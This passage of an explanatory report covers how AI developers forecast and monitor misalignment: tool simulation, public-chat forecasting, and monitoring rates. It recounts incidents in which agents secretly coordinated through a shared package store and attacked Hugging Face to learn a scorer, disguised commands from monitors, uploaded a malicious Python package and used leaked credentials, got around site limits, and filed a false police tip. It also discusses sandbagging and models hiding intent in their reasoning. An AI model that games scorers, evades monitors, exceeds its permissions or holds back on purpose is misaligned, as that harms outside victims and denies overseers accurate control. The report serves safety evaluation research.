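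To address this, OpenAI has a second model simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex. The simulator could see what happened in the original task, a copy of the code from that date, and a database of past tool responses, and it had read-only access to some network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

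GPT-5.4 misbehaved in the simulation at close to the rates seen when employees used it. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Simulation is easier when a new model takes the same actions as its predecessor, because the model simulating the tools can copy the real results. If the new model tries something its predecessor never did, the simulating model has to invent the result, and these are the cases where developers most want to know what the new model would do.

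### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer of an AI model has access to its users' private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat, a public dataset, could be used instead. WildChat contains a million conversations that people contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI, so they could check their results against private data.

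Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of the conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about three, although 5% were off by more than a factor of 11. In the main paper's comparison of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

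Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours connected with long tasks and tools as for other behaviours. WildChat contains little of that kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

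Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, their ranking almost perfectly matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for hostile audits (rank correlation 0.97). One possible explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour under pressure. Another is that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as weak handling of uncertainty, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. An OpenAI model judged all the replies and could favour its own family. A second OpenAI judge gave nearly the same order, but this doesn't rule out such favouritism.

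### Failures that simulation can't measure

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 500 times in 100 million messages. A rarer failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

Even measurable rates can be based on only a few cases. The forecast for extremism, 1.3 per 100,000, amounts to two or three replies in a sample of 200,000. With so few cases, chance alone could make the forecast wrong by a large factor, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

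Users also change. A more capable model will attract new requests that a replay of last month's conversations will miss. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week under one model than they did when a new model arrived. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of that variation. The team suggests replaying only the most recent conversations.

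Each simulation covers a single reply, so it can't capture harm that builds up as a user responds to the new model. Preliminary experiments with several turns didn't improve the estimates of the tracked behaviours. The graders also depend on readable reasoning to recognise some kinds of deceit. If a model learned to conceal its intentions in its reasoning, the forecast and the check after release would both be too low, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

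### What monitoring adds

A developer can look for rarer failures by monitoring real use, because it has far more real transcripts than it could practically simulate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports some of the rates Anthropic found through monitoring. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%, or one in 500,000. The second rate is below the limit that OpenAI gives for its simulations.

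An agent may produce hundreds of outputs in a single task, so a low rate per output can mean a noticeable rate per task. If each output had an independent 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, about 2% of tasks with 200 outputs would include at least one case. The figures cover only what the monitor caught. If it missed half of the dishonest outputs, the true rate would be twice the measured rate.

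Serious incidents show what such rates leave out, because they often depend on an unusual combination of circumstances.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate by leaving messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

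Many of the agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings that proved success, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

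A test that runs one agent at a time could have shown that these models look for ways to cheat on impossible tasks, but not that hundreds of agents would divide up the work. A simulation of ChatGPT replies would have missed that division of work too. To catch it, testers would have needed to run many agents at once on shared software and include some impossible tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype not intended for release, so a safety check tied to a public launch might never have covered it.

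The 700 cases are closer to a single event than to 700 independent failures, because most of the attackers joined through the same message board, which one agent had set up. If that agent had not found the shared store, or if the tasks had been possible, there might have been no attackers at all. The share of agents that attacked, which would be 1.75% if OpenAI launched 40,000, is therefore not a failure rate, and one event is very little evidence of how often to expect another.

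METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. There was so much to read that the team had to delegate much of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI broadened the data it provided after METR pointed out that the earlier sets were incomplete. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands. The disguises were small in scale, but they should concern any developer whose monitoring relies on accurate transcripts.

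### Anthropic's incidents

Claude models also attacked real systems during tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving seven runs, in which the model was told it had no internet access when it did. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

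Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe beyond the seven runs, a rate of about one in 69 million. The situation that led to them hardly ever arose, but when Anthropic rebuilt it as a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

Suppose a model meets such a situation once in ten million tasks and does harm in 80% of them. A simulation of a million tasks would have only about an 8% chance of including a case of harm, but a tester who knew which situation to build would almost certainly see one within five runs. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe because the company had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was a simulation.

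The company learned from the incidents what to test, and its models get different results on the new test. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

The investigation also found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and that Anthropic's new monitors, which can stop a model while it is working, reliably catch such behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

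Another case came from outside testers who had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the AI Security Institute's 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. The runs were a hacking exercise with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary use.

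### Small actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, used link shorteners to get around a tool's limits, and submitted a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

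Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account through a Philadelphia police form on 18 July. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages when it reached a page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

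A test on copies of real websites could have caught this failure at little expense if some of the pages had forms with serious consequences and the grader checked what the model submitted. A test of chat replies would have missed it because nothing in the task looks like a harmful request. One false tip isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, which would also require counting the pages with sensitive forms that the model visited without submitting the form.

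According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Until then, the company's incident reports would have shown no cases of this kind. A low count of known incidents can therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that nobody has searched the right logs yet. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

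### Poor work that looks honest

The failures described so far left visible traces, such as a message board or a submitted form. Sandbagging would be harder to see. For example, a model might complete 30% of programming tasks when told they will make AI more capable, but only 20% of equally hard tasks when told they are for safety research, and never mention holding back.

A replay of real conversations would probably miss a model that holds back on some tasks because of their stated purpose. A grader who reads one weak piece of work can't easily tell whether the model failed or held back. Detecting this requires running matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, then comparing the average results. A developer can run such a test before release, but only if someone has thought of the possibility that the model might hold back.

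### The revised risk rating

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on a personal blog, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic still thought the evidence could support the older rating, so this was a small change in judgement, and it was not based on a measured failure rate. Anthropic released the report before it had found the false police tip or published its full assessment of the hacking incidents.

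Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk that its models help people make known chemical or biological weapons, after discovering a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Tests of a working classifier can't reveal such a gap, so someone has to keep checking that the protections in use are the ones that passed.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. It wants investigators to examine what drove each model's behaviour and how training produced it. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic has agreed to give METR at least eight weeks of wide access to investigate its four hacking incidents. If companies also recorded how often each kind of situation arose without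 an incident, outsiders could begin to calculate failure rates from the logs.
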